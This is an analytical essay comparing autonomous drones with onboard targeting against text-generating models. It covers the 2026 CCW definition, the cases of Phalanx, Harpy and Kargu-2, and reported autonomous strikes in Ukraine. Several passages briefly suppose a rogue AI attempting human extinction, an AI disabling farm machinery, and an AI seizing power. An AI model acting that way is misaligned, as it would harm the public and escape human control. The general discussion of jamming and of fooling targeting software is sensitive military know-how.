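# Autonomous weapons with onboard targeting: how the risks of drone swarms with facial recognition differ from those of text-generating models

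## Autonomous weapons, onboard targeting and language models

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target by itself once someone has activated it. United Nations documents call such weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. They are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. Since 1980, the US Navy has had a radar-guided gun that fires on incoming missiles without an operator aiming it. The parts have since become smaller and cheaper, and a cheap drone can now carry a camera and a computer able to recognise vehicles and people. When that computer also picks the target, the drone has onboard targeting and needs no radio link to a pilot at the moment of attack.

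Much of the public debate about AI concerns language models, which developers train to produce text. Some writers think small armed drones that find and attack people on their own are a more acute danger, meaning that the harm is nearer in time, more direct, and quicker once someone uses the system. Whether they are right depends partly on which weapons count as autonomous. Many weapons that newspapers call autonomous leave the choice of target to a person, while some older weapons that nobody calls killer robots select targets themselves.

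### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lays out the sequence that NATO uses for targets that turn up at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. This section uses five steps. Finding means picking something out of the scene, identifying means working out what or who it is, and selecting means deciding to attack it rather than something else or nothing. Engaging means applying force, and assessing means looking at the result. Machines took over parts of this process long ago without much controversy. Heat-seeking missiles were first used in combat in 1958, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington defence think tank.

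The table shows who performs each step in four kinds of system. Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last stretch of flight to a target a human has chosen. A decision-support system proposes targets or ranks information for a human, who makes the decision.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
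| Find | Pilot, by video | Pilot, by video | Software, within an area people set | Software, searching images and other intelligence |
| Identify | Pilot | Pilot | Software, against a stored description | Software proposes, an analyst checks |
| Select | Pilot | Pilot, who marks the target | Software | A human, often from a ranked list |
| Engage | Pilot steers to impact | Software steers the last stretch | Software | A separate weapon, on a human's order |
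| Assess | Pilot or another observer | Usually another observer | Software in some systems, otherwise people afterwards | Analysts, with the software's help |

In practice, the distinctions are less clear than the last column suggests. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly checks whether a suspect telephone is at a given address before it raises an alert. Neither applies force, and a person must make at least one decision between the system's output and any strike. However, Sari adds that in some cases the person may only confirm what the software has proposed.

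The autonomous weapon's column also leaves out much human work. Before launch, people decide what kind of thing the weapon may attack and where it may look. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019) describes a process that then runs from sensor through analysis to force without human involvement. A target profile is the stored description that the weapon compares with its sensor data. In a planned NATO operation, by contrast, a target passes through political approval, intelligence work, legal review and ranking, and then a last check just before the strike that this is the right person or object. Sari argues that no deployed weapon runs that whole sequence, since it would need something like the computing power of an intelligence headquarters and a way of judging how far to trust a source. The weapon selects the particular vehicle or person to attack by matching it to a category that humans chose,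 which is a smaller role than "the machine decides whom to kill" implies.

Military writers often classify weapons by whether a human is "in the loop" and must approve each attack, "on the loop" and can watch and stop one, or "out of the loop" and can do neither after launch. US policy mainly distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further intervention. The Congressional Research Service (2024) points out that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple radar-seeking drone may therefore be fully autonomous, while a sophisticated drone is semi-autonomous if its pilot picks every target.

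### The definition that states agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) adopted a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) by consensus. The GGE works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The characterisation developed through a series of drafts, including the GGE's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025. The table compares that draft with the final paragraph 25, which Sari quotes and analyses in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

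| Element | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| Its functions | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
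| Loss of life | Only in a sub-paragraph: non-lethal use does not take a system out of the definition | In the main clause: "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| The human | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |
| Targets set by humans | Setting the target's parameters does not take a system out | Choosing a category of targets does not take a system out; choosing the specific target or group does |

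The word "identify" caused trouble because the definition joins its verbs with "and". If a system must identify, select and engage targets by itself, assigning any one of those functions to a person takes it outside the definition, so each added verb reduces the range of weapons covered. Some delegations wanted a broad definition because they feared that a weapon would otherwise be exempt if an officer merely approved the machine's proposals without scrutiny. Others feared that a broad definition would include homing missiles that their forces already use lawfully.

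The drafts changed accordingly. In 2019 the group wrote "identification, selection or engagement", and a text of November 2024 had "identify and/or select". In May 2025 the Chair deleted "identify", reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Several states replied that these are two distinct phases of targeting, and the verb was restored in December. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also changed its position. In 2015 it had treated identification as part of selection, but in 2025 it proposed restoring the separate verb, with a definition.

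That definition, roughly that a system scans its surroundings and matches a person or object to a profile, was removed before December. Sari counts five meanings of "identify" in the group's records: detecting that something is there, confirming that it is the intended target, matching it to a profile, writing the profile before launch, and classifying something as a military objective under the law. Software can do the first three after launch. People do the fourth, and whether a machine may ever do the fifth is legally disputed. Sari would return to "select and engage", with selection read broadly, because a human who keeps either identification or selection is in effect choosing the target in advance. This is a good argument, and it shifts attention from the verbs to which tasks the operator and the machine each perform.

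The phrase "without intervention" was difficult to apply both before and after launch. People at least program every weapon before launch, so no weapon would qualify if programming counted as intervention. The sub-paragraph on target parameters deals with that. Nobody touches an ordinary homing missile after launch, so most missiles would qualify if only the flight counted. In March 2026 the drafters added a sentence to exclude weapons whose specific targets the attacking personnel have determined. According to the United Nations automatic transcript, the Chair said for the record hours before the report's adoption that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping the personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon still falls within the definition if the system determines what to attack within a class of targets.

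The Chair also stated that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, and that neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function matters. According to Sari, now that "functionally integrated" has been removed, a sensor in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because its data could feed one, and states might then have to review it legally as a weapon. The paragraph remains a working characterisation, open to revision, and it does not forbid the weapons that fit it.

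### Four hard cases

A landmine kills with no operator present, and nobody can call it off. On the usual view it is still not an autonomous weapon, because it reacts to a footstep without comparing targets with a profile or choosing between them. The CCW's expert group has left mines to a separate CCW protocol. Still, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is nearly how that protocol describes a mine.

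The ship's gun mentioned at the start is the American Phalanx, which more than twenty other states have adopted. It searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement. Britain argued in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets by parameters its controller has set but does not select them by its own reasoning. That defence looks weak under the September text, in which setting the parameters is no longer enough to exclude a system. The gun usually fires at missiles with nobody aboard, but a weapon of this kind can also fire on crewed aircraft, and the definition depends on capability. Phalanx therefore seems to fall within the definition, although few people worry about it because it fires at military objects, mostly far from civilians. The December draft left room for excluding certain types of system later, and Phalanx is an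 obvious candidate.

Israel's Harpy fits the definition more clearly. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures, and dives on a match without human approval. Operators choose the area and the library, but the weapon selects the individual radar. An American anti-radar missile fired at one known radar homes in much the same way, but it falls outside the definition because a person chose that radar. The missile comes closer to meeting the definition if the crew widens its search to let it attack any radar of that type.

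A drone that completes its strike after jamming has cut the radio link may be using terminal guidance or selecting its own target. If the pilot marked one vehicle and the software merely follows it, this is terminal guidance because a person chose the target, even though nobody could have stopped the attack in its last seconds. If the software loses the vehicle and searches for another of the same type, it selects the target itself, as Harpy does. The case is less clear when the drone loses the vehicle behind trees and then locks onto one of four similar vehicles as the original. Its designers meant the software to confirm the pilot's choice, but it may have selected a new target.

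The definition is harder to apply when a human selects a group of targets. CNAS describes an American missile designed to release six submunitions over a concentration of armour that a human had selected. Each submunition would then find its own vehicle to attack. On the Chair's reading, that weapon falls outside the definition, and so would a drone sent against a particular column of trucks, even though software chooses the truck. The wording also leaves unclear how to classify a drone that can either select its own target or attack one marked by a pilot. Read strictly, "capable of" would include this drone on every flight, but the exclusion would exempt it whenever a pilot had marked the target. An inspector examining the drone might not be able to tell which mode it would use, because the difference can lie in a software setting.

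### From an image to a target, and from text to text

A camera frame reaches the onboard computer as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each point. A vision model uses a long series of calculations to turn this grid into a short list of rectangles on the image, each with a label such as "truck" or "person" and a score, commonly between 0 and 1. Developers train the model on many thousands of images that people have labelled, rather than writing a description of what a truck looks like. After each batch of images, a training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to bring its answers closer to the labels.

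Ordinary software turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold that people set beforehand. Suppose the threshold for "rocket launcher" is 0.80 and a parked lorry scores 0.83. On a piloted drone, the software draws a box on a screen, and the pilot may look again. On an autonomous weapon, the same score can start an attack. With a higher threshold, the software would mistake fewer lorries for launchers but miss more real launchers, and whoever set the threshold did so without seeing this scene. A score of 0.83 also does not mean that the model is right 83% of the time, especially in snow or smoke that its training images lacked. Sari makes the legal version of this point: the fact that rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class does not establish whether a particular object is one. The label "person" is even less adequate for identifying a lawful target, because it does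 not distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering.

Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them into numbers, from which a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The output is text on a screen unless someone connects the model to other software. An agent is a language model with such tools attached, which carry out what it writes by running a program, sending a message or operating equipment.

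Both kinds of model learn from examples, and neither contains a list of rules that an inspector could check for mistakes. Testers can measure how often a model errs on the cases they try, but they have much more trouble predicting which new cases it will get wrong. A model may also give a wrong answer with a high score or in confident prose.

A compact vision model for detecting objects has between a few million and tens of millions of parameters and runs on a small computer inside the drone. Leading language models have hundreds of billions or more and run in data centres, although smaller ones fit on a laptop or phone. The vision model takes images and returns labels from a fixed list, so it can do little beyond the task its developers gave it. A language model accepts almost any request written in words, and many current ones also accept images.

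## The argument that armed drones are the more acute danger

A language model can attempt far more than a drone's software can, so the claim that drones are the more acute danger needs an argument. No single text sets out that argument in full. The version below combines claims from testimony, essays and interviews, many of them by researchers who want governments to restrict autonomous weapons.

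1. A weapon's output is force, while a text does nothing until someone acts on it.
2. The harm is fast, and nobody can undo it.
3. Present technology is enough, without general intelligence.
4. One person can direct force that once took many people.
5. Whoever launches the weapons can pick targets by identity or appearance.
6. Few rules bind such weapons.

Conclusion: small armed drones that choose their own targets pose a more acute risk than language models do.

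The conclusion compares armed drones with language models, but premises 3 to 6 describe only drones. Those premises support the claim that drones are the more acute danger only if language models lack the same features, and to some extent language models share them. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that one motivated person with AI's help could potentially do what used to take teams of experts, which is premise 4 applied to software. So most of the comparison rests on premises 1 and 2, which state that text needs someone to act on it and that a weapon's harm is faster and more final.

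### Who holds which premises

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, has done more than anyone to popularise premises 3 to 5. He started a petition that 30,000 people signed and was behind *Slaughterbots*, a short film about lethal mini-drones. In June 2023 he told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a weapon is considerably easier to design than a self-driving car (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said the car needs "eight 9s" of reliability (99.999999%), while a weapon typically has at most one (90%).

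Russell added that because the weapons need no pilots, one person or a small group can launch as many as they can afford, perhaps tens of thousands and conceivably millions. He guessed that each might cost as little as a landmine, about £6. Attackers could select people by ethnicity, gender or age, and would leave no radioactive wasteland. He thought this would make the drones much more useful than nuclear weapons for mass killing.

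Russell's claim is narrower than his campaign's slogans. He said that human pilots will outperform autonomous systems at small scale for the foreseeable future, so the danger comes from mass production. He thinks the spread of the software is inevitable and would aim a ban at the physical weapons. He also treats autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft as a separate discussion. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) had already said that he does not want to ban every military use of AI, since some, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could be beneficial.

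Russell does not hold this conclusion, however. In the same testimony he said that the technologies underlying language models may well prove impossible to control properly. He went further in November 2026. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that he expects that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, could within a year pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people. When he told the journalist Danny Fortson that autonomous weapons are "much more dangerous than nuclear weapons", he was not comparing them with language models. He comes closest to premise 1 in a remark that Tanit Koch reports, that it is no great loss if an AI spams people, but if it controls nuclear codes or lethal weapons, "we're toast". Even that remark concerns what people connect an AI to, and they could connect a language model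 to a weapon.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, comes closer to making the whole argument. In *The one job that will disappear by 2062*, an extract from his book on the future of AI, he writes, "It is not smart AI but stupid AI that I fear." He means machines that have the authority to kill but can't judge well enough whom to kill, which is premise 3 with an added worry about mistakes. He also holds premise 4, writing that an attacker once had to persuade, train, feed and pay an army, but now one programmer will be able to control hundreds or even thousands of weapons.

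Walsh, in *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, which he sent to the same Lords committee in April 2023, expects terrorists and rogue states to use autonomous weapons before they are accurate enough for a responsible army. A weapon that kills the wrong people half the time may spread more terror than an accurate one. If he is right, better targeting would attract careful armies without deterring anyone else.

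Walsh also gives an argument for premise 6. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but in his view it does not deal with proliferation, terrorism or global insecurity. Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?* (2026), an AFP report from the eve of the November talks in Geneva, describes similar concern about the lack of legal frameworks. Still, as Russell told the peers, existing law already bans any weapon that cannot comply with it. The premise is easier to defend if it claims only that few rules address these weapons specifically.

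Strong warnings about autonomous weapons are easy to find, but they do not show that these weapons are more dangerous than text-generating models. *The weaponization of artificial intelligence* (Dresp-Langley, 2023), for example, calls machines that can kill without human control "an unprecedented threat to humankind", but a threat can be unprecedented without being greater than another new one.

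Some researchers consider advanced AI models more dangerous than armed drones. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote of AI development, "No other human activity poses this level of danger" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Both fear future systems more capable than people, so someone can agree with them about superintelligence and still consider armed drones a more acute danger than today's chatbots.

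### Noah Smith on what text can do

The economist Noah Smith made the most detailed case for the second half of premise 1 in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), a post on his newsletter, Noahpinion. He asked whether large language models (LLMs) could cause human extinction, which is a much higher bar than acute danger. He listed the ways humanity might die out fairly quickly: nuclear war, bioweapons, other catastrophes such as an asteroid strike, mass suicide, extermination by robots, and environmental collapse. He then asked how a program that only produces text could bring any of them about.

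Smith argued that a government putting an AI in charge of nuclear weapons would almost certainly choose a quantitative algorithm over a chatbot, and that robots do not act on prose unless someone foolishly builds them to. A model could tell terrorists how to make a weapon, but it would have learned the method from published text that a determined reader could find without it. A model might also persuade people to do terrible things, but cults and despots already do this, he wrote, and safeguards that cannot survive persuasion will eventually fail even without AI. A rogue model would also have to attempt extinction among its first crimes, because smaller ones would put people on guard. He concluded that there was "no plausible mechanism" for a chatbot to cause human extinction.

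A reader objected under the post that people in AI safety worried about what the current chatbots showed was coming, and that hardly any of them believed those chatbots would destroy the world. The argument about robots also wrongly assumed that a model can only produce text, when an agent can use its text to take actions.

Smith came to a similar view. In February 2026, he argued in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) that AI has left humanity with little control over its destiny. Readers asked why he was no longer as optimistic as he had been in 2023. He replied in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that this was partly because he had been in a bad mood while his rabbit was ill, and partly because he had earlier misunderstood the technology. He had treated "chatbot" and "language model" as the same thing, but a chatbot is only one way of using a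 model. Models can also learn computer code, which is easier for them than human language because a program can be run to see whether it works. They now write and run code from start to finish with little human help.

He still thinks he was right about the models of early 2023, and that he would have been right in general had he written "chatbots". Premise 1 then holds only in a narrower form. The claim that "a text needs someone to act on it" is true when a person reads a model's answers, but not when the same model's answers go straight to a computer that executes them.

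Smith's new ranking also puts killer machines near the bottom. He reasons that an AI would need to control mines, chip factories, data centres and robot factories before it could do without people, and that robotics is still rudimentary. He calls hunting humans down with an army of robots "fairly hard". He thinks starving them by disabling farm machinery would be easier, and AI-assisted bioterrorism worries him most. A supporter of the drone argument can accept all of this, because Smith is asking what could kill everyone, which excludes an attack that kills a thousand people in an afternoon.

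### Bruce Schneier on physical effect

In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier focuses on physical force rather than text. He worries about AI and robotics because they "affect the world in a direct, physical manner" and are vulnerable to class breaks. In 2023 he had signed a one-sentence public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. He explains in the essay that he does not expect AI to cause extinction, and that he took the statement to mean a risk worth serious attention but not panic.

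A class break is a flaw that lets an attacker defeat every system of one type at once. A pilot's error affects one aircraft, but if ten thousand drones run the same recognition software, anyone who discovers an error in it can exploit that error across the whole fleet. For example, Russell told the Lords that a printed pattern could make a weapon's software classify a lamppost as a tank.

Schneier's view supports the idea that a system is more dangerous when it can act physically. It gives less support to a sharp line between weapons and software, because class breaks are a property of software. He raises the same worry about internet-connected cars, which are not designed to hurt people. An AI system that found a flaw in such cars could use it to cause physical harm without a weapon.

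### Fast harm, and harm that nobody can undo

Premise 2 combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. A drone needs only seconds to select a person and strike, and the death is permanent. Both claims are plainly true of a single attack.

Walsh compares autonomous weapons to trading programs, which can react to one another and make prices collapse. An exchange can then halt the market and unwind the transactions. If autonomous weapons facing each other across the Korean demilitarised zone reacted in the same way, he writes, nobody could undo the start of a world war. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the defence analyst Paul Scharre, recalls a case in which a human pause mattered. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, received an alert from a warning system that the United States had launched five missiles. He reasoned that a real attack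 would involve more missiles, so he did not report one.

Onboard targeting makes Walsh's worry more serious, because a drone that needs no radio link may have none through which anyone could call it off. However, he argues by analogy and gives no example of autonomous weapons setting each other off. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders a second at almost no cost. Drones have to fly to their targets, and each attack uses some of them up, so commanders have more time to stop launching than a stock exchange has to halt trading. That time may not help much if the first salvo has already killed enough people to start a war.

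The main reply to premise 2 is that some digital harms are also fast and irreversible. Russell warns that once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, copies spread and no one can recall them. Leaked medical records cannot be made private again. In Smith's farming example, a malicious update stops tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines, and people begin to starve within weeks. Smith doubts that this would end in collapse, because AI development is fragmented and people could probably use a different model to repair the software. Even so, any deaths before the repair would be irreversible.

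Whether someone can undo a harm depends more on its final effects than on whether it began with a drone or a computer. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, but it cannot reverse the harm to a victim who missed an operation because the money was gone.

The speed at which a weapon kills can also be a misleading measure of its danger. An engineered disease would take far longer than a drone to kill its victims, but it might be harder to stop, because the delay helps only if somebody notices the release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader its reporters ask privately about their worst fear names a pathogen that spreads "too silently, widely and quickly to stop".

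A loss that the victims cannot recover from also differs from one that society cannot recover from. Grey and Segerie explain that the second kind gets special attention because nobody can learn from the mistake and build better safeguards after an existential catastrophe. A drone strike is final for the people it kills, but investigators can examine the wreckage and governments can change the rules. Premise 2 is false as a general claim about physical and digital harm, but it holds for typical cases, because most bad answers from a chatbot leave somebody time to notice and most drone attacks do not.

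### Four questions in the word "dangerous"

People who disagree about whether drones or language models are more dangerous are often answering different questions. They may be asking how soon a system could do harm, how directly its output leads to injury, how likely each use is to cause harm, or how bad the worst outcome would be. "Acute" covers the first two, along with speed. A high rank on one of the four is weak evidence of a high rank on the others.

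In July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three Ukrainian civilians. *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026) summarises the *New York Times* investigation: people programmed the drone to fly to the area, and software on a commercial Nvidia chip reportedly selected the object to hit. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, doubts that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had decided that it would attack gas tanks and had chosen which station to send it towards (*The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, Jacobin, 2026). Under the characterisation that states adopted in September, the drone would still count as an autonomous weapon if people had chosen only gas tanks as a category, but it might not if they had chosen that station's tanks. Either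 way, this kind of weapon ranks as high as possible on "how soon" because it has already killed people, though one such drone ranks low on "how bad at worst".

A modern anti-tank mine can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and some models count passing vehicles so that they explode only once a whole column is inside the minefield. No person makes a decision between detection and explosion, so the harm could hardly be more direct. Yet Sparrow finds it "hard to get too worried" about such mines. A mine that works as designed won't explode under a farmer's tractor, and at worst it destroys only what is on top of it.

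The expected harm from a technology is roughly the chance of serious harm in one use, multiplied by the number of uses and the severity of the harm. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones at people and half of them kill one person each, causing 500 deaths. Suppose also that a chatbot contributes to a death once in ten million conversations, and that people hold ten billion conversations with it, for a total of 1,000 deaths. In this invented example, the chatbot is five million times less likely to contribute to a death in any one use, but it contributes to more deaths overall because it is used far more often. Someone who compares only single uses will always rank the weapon as more dangerous, because it is designed to cause harm.

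Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI 'could kill us all'* (2026) reports that Hubinger describes the risk from present AI systems as "low" but worries that later systems could improve themselves until they threatened humanity's existence. On this view, advanced AI is the less immediate danger, but its worst case is the most severe.

Not everyone accepts the top ranking. A team at RAND studied how AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. One member reports in Scientific American that it would be very hard, though not completely impossible, and that the team does not think AI could do it with nuclear weapons. Experts still see considerable risk short of extinction. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts, who put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years at 10% or more and named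 cyberattacks among the top priorities. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists expert ratings of 18% for the concentration of power and 12.8% for false or misleading information, neither of which requires a weapon.

Drones are further from posing a catastrophic risk than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. If a million drones each killed one person, it would be the deadliest single attack in history. Many more people would suffer the effects, but the dead would number about one eight-hundredth of that threshold. To reach it, the drones would probably have to set off something larger, such as the accidental war that Walsh fears.

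Walsh's writing shows that the two rankings are compatible. In September 2026, after warning about autonomous weapons for more than a decade, he ranked five extinction scenarios from least to most probable in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*. He ranked a superintelligence with unimaginable methods as least probable, followed by one that pursues a badly chosen goal, a scenario he thinks confuses intelligence with power. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* lists the other three as engineered pandemics, nuclear miscalculation and social disruption through misinformation. Walsh's five scenarios do not include swarms of small armed drones.

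## Drones that find and attack targets without a radio link

The third premise, that present technology is enough, is easier to test than the others because the war between Russia and Ukraine provides evidence. Since 2022 both armies have built small attack drones in enormous numbers, and both are now trying out drones that pick their own targets. They are doing so in large part because radio links fail, often just before the drone reaches its target.

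### Why jamming moves the choice of target onto the drone

The pilot of a small attack drone depends on two radio signals, one that carries commands to the drone and one that carries video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the pilot's screen goes blank or the drone stops responding. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer one kilometre from the drone can match a transmitter ten kilometres away with a hundredth of the power. Defenders usually put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the link tends to fail in the last stretch of flight. Hills and buildings can also block the signal then, as the drone descends behind them.

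Designers have four main ways of coping with a lost radio link, and they differ in who ends up choosing the target.

| What the drone does | Who chooses the target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Turns back or lands | The pilot, on some later flight | The attack fails |
| Trails a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio | The pilot, who watches until impact | The cable limits range and can snag |
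| Follows a target marked before the link failed | The pilot | Nobody can call the attack off |
| Searches an area for a type of target | Software | Nobody sees what it has found |

Turning back is the most cautious response to a lost radio link. Michael Klare writes in Common Dreams that autonomous American systems would supposedly have this safeguard if they lost contact with their supervisors. But an army whose enemy jams its signals every day would bring many of its drones home unused.

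Fibre-optic cable lets a human pilot control a drone without a radio link that can be jammed. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video. Russia and Ukraine have both flown such drones in large numbers since 2024, often over 10 to 20 kilometres. The fibre adds weight, catches on trees and power lines, and sometimes breaks, and every drone needs a pilot for the whole flight. But the pilot can see the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last second, which a pilot relying on radio often cannot do.

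Jamming does not make autonomy unavoidable, because a pilot can control a drone through a cable. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that commanders may soon feel that removing humans is "less a choice and more a practical necessity". Jamming does push armies toward autonomy, most strongly where the target lies beyond the cable's reach or where an army has more drones than pilots.

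### Libya in 2020

In March 2021 the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya described what many newspapers took to be the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon. In the spring of 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, had driven back commander Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that piloted combat drones or lethal autonomous weapon systems "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating soldiers and their supply convoys. Its example of an autonomous system was the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter of about seven kilograms that one soldier can carry. The panel added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link.

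The panel documented that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it did not document an attack in which the drone chose its own target. "Remotely engaged" suggests a human at the controls, and the "or" makes it unclear which weapon did what. The sentence about the data link describes only what the drone could do. The passage does not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or give a date or place for an attack without an operator.

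The maker, STM, advertised the drone's autonomy, but its chief executive told Nikkei in 2021 that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The company's films show an operator picking the target and the drone making only the final dive. That is terminal guidance, which falls outside the characterisation of autonomous weapons that states agreed in September 2026. If the panel was right about the programming, the characterisation does cover the weapon, because it depends on what a system is capable of doing. Either way, Libya is poor evidence that software had chosen people to kill by 2020.

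### Terminal guidance in Ukraine and Russia

Terminal guidance has a much better record. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation into Russian drones, notes that terminal guidance is the only way armies have so far used machine vision at scale. The software keeps the marked object in the centre of the camera's view and steers towards it, so the strike can still succeed if the radio link is lost.

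In a 2025 study of Ukraine's military AI, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, wrote that this kind of software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs fewer than one and a half drones per hit instead of nearly seven. The ranges are broad estimates, and no one ran a controlled trial in which the same pilots attacked the same targets with and without the software. Jamming, weather and the pilot's skill all affect the result, and skilled units may have received the better drones first. Still, a gap this large probably reflects a real improvement.

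None of this makes the drone an autonomous weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military AI by Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), argues that a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. The hit rates, for example, show that software can follow a truck that a pilot has marked, which is far easier than deciding which truck, if any, to attack.

Some drones in service fall between the two. LB.ua's interview *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development", 2026) describes the Bumblebee, which Ukraine's Khartiia brigade flies. Its maker is Swift Beat, a company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The drone's software picks out a particular target from a library of targets, locks on and completes the attack, with or without a pilot, even under jamming. "Without a pilot" might mean that the pilot's part ends once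 he has approved a target, or that he never sees one, and the Bumblebee is an autonomous weapon only in the second case.

In Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), Ukrainian troops say that people still make the decision to attack, although the drones can find, track and destroy a target. Their account is plausible, but a drone that can already do all three needs no new hardware to attack without human approval.

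### Drones that reportedly chose for themselves

The boldest claim of an attack without a radio link comes from the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. In June 2026 he told New Scientist about a test in about mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in eastern Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked with no further human input. On the drones' selectivity, AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "everything it sees will be killed."

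The drones sent back no video, so nobody watched the attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, piloted drones inspected the area later, and the losses were thought to include "a couple of soldiers, one truck". That is a modest result for ten drones that were supposed to kill everything in the area. It is also hard to tell which weapon killed someone on a busy front line. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated it.

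The manufacturer has an interest in seeming advanced, but he also described something his government officially says it does not do. If his account is accurate, the drones closely fit the September characterisation, because people chose only the area. According to Small Wars Journal, the test would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That is true only if one discounts the UN panel's report on Libya, published five years earlier, and there is some reason to discount it.

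The evidence is stronger for the Russian drone that killed three civilians at Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, the case over which Robert Sparrow had doubts. Ukrainian investigators could examine wreckage there. Meduza lists what they found:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for talking to an operator.
- The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of the group transmitted radio signals.
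- A small commercial computer on board held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course.
- The computer was not encrypted, and experts said its code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

A missing antenna shows that nobody was flying the drone at the end, but it may have been flying to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. Only the code supports the claim that software selected the target, and that claim comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Reporters photographed computers from two other drones, but the *Times* article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

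The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building next to the petrol station and exploded nearby. Its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it hit none, so nobody can tell from the impact which tank it had selected, or whether it had selected one at all. Bondar nevertheless calls it the first documented case in which an autonomous Russian drone killed civilians. The drone missed and three people still died, which supports Toby Walsh's point that such a weapon need not be accurate to be dangerous.

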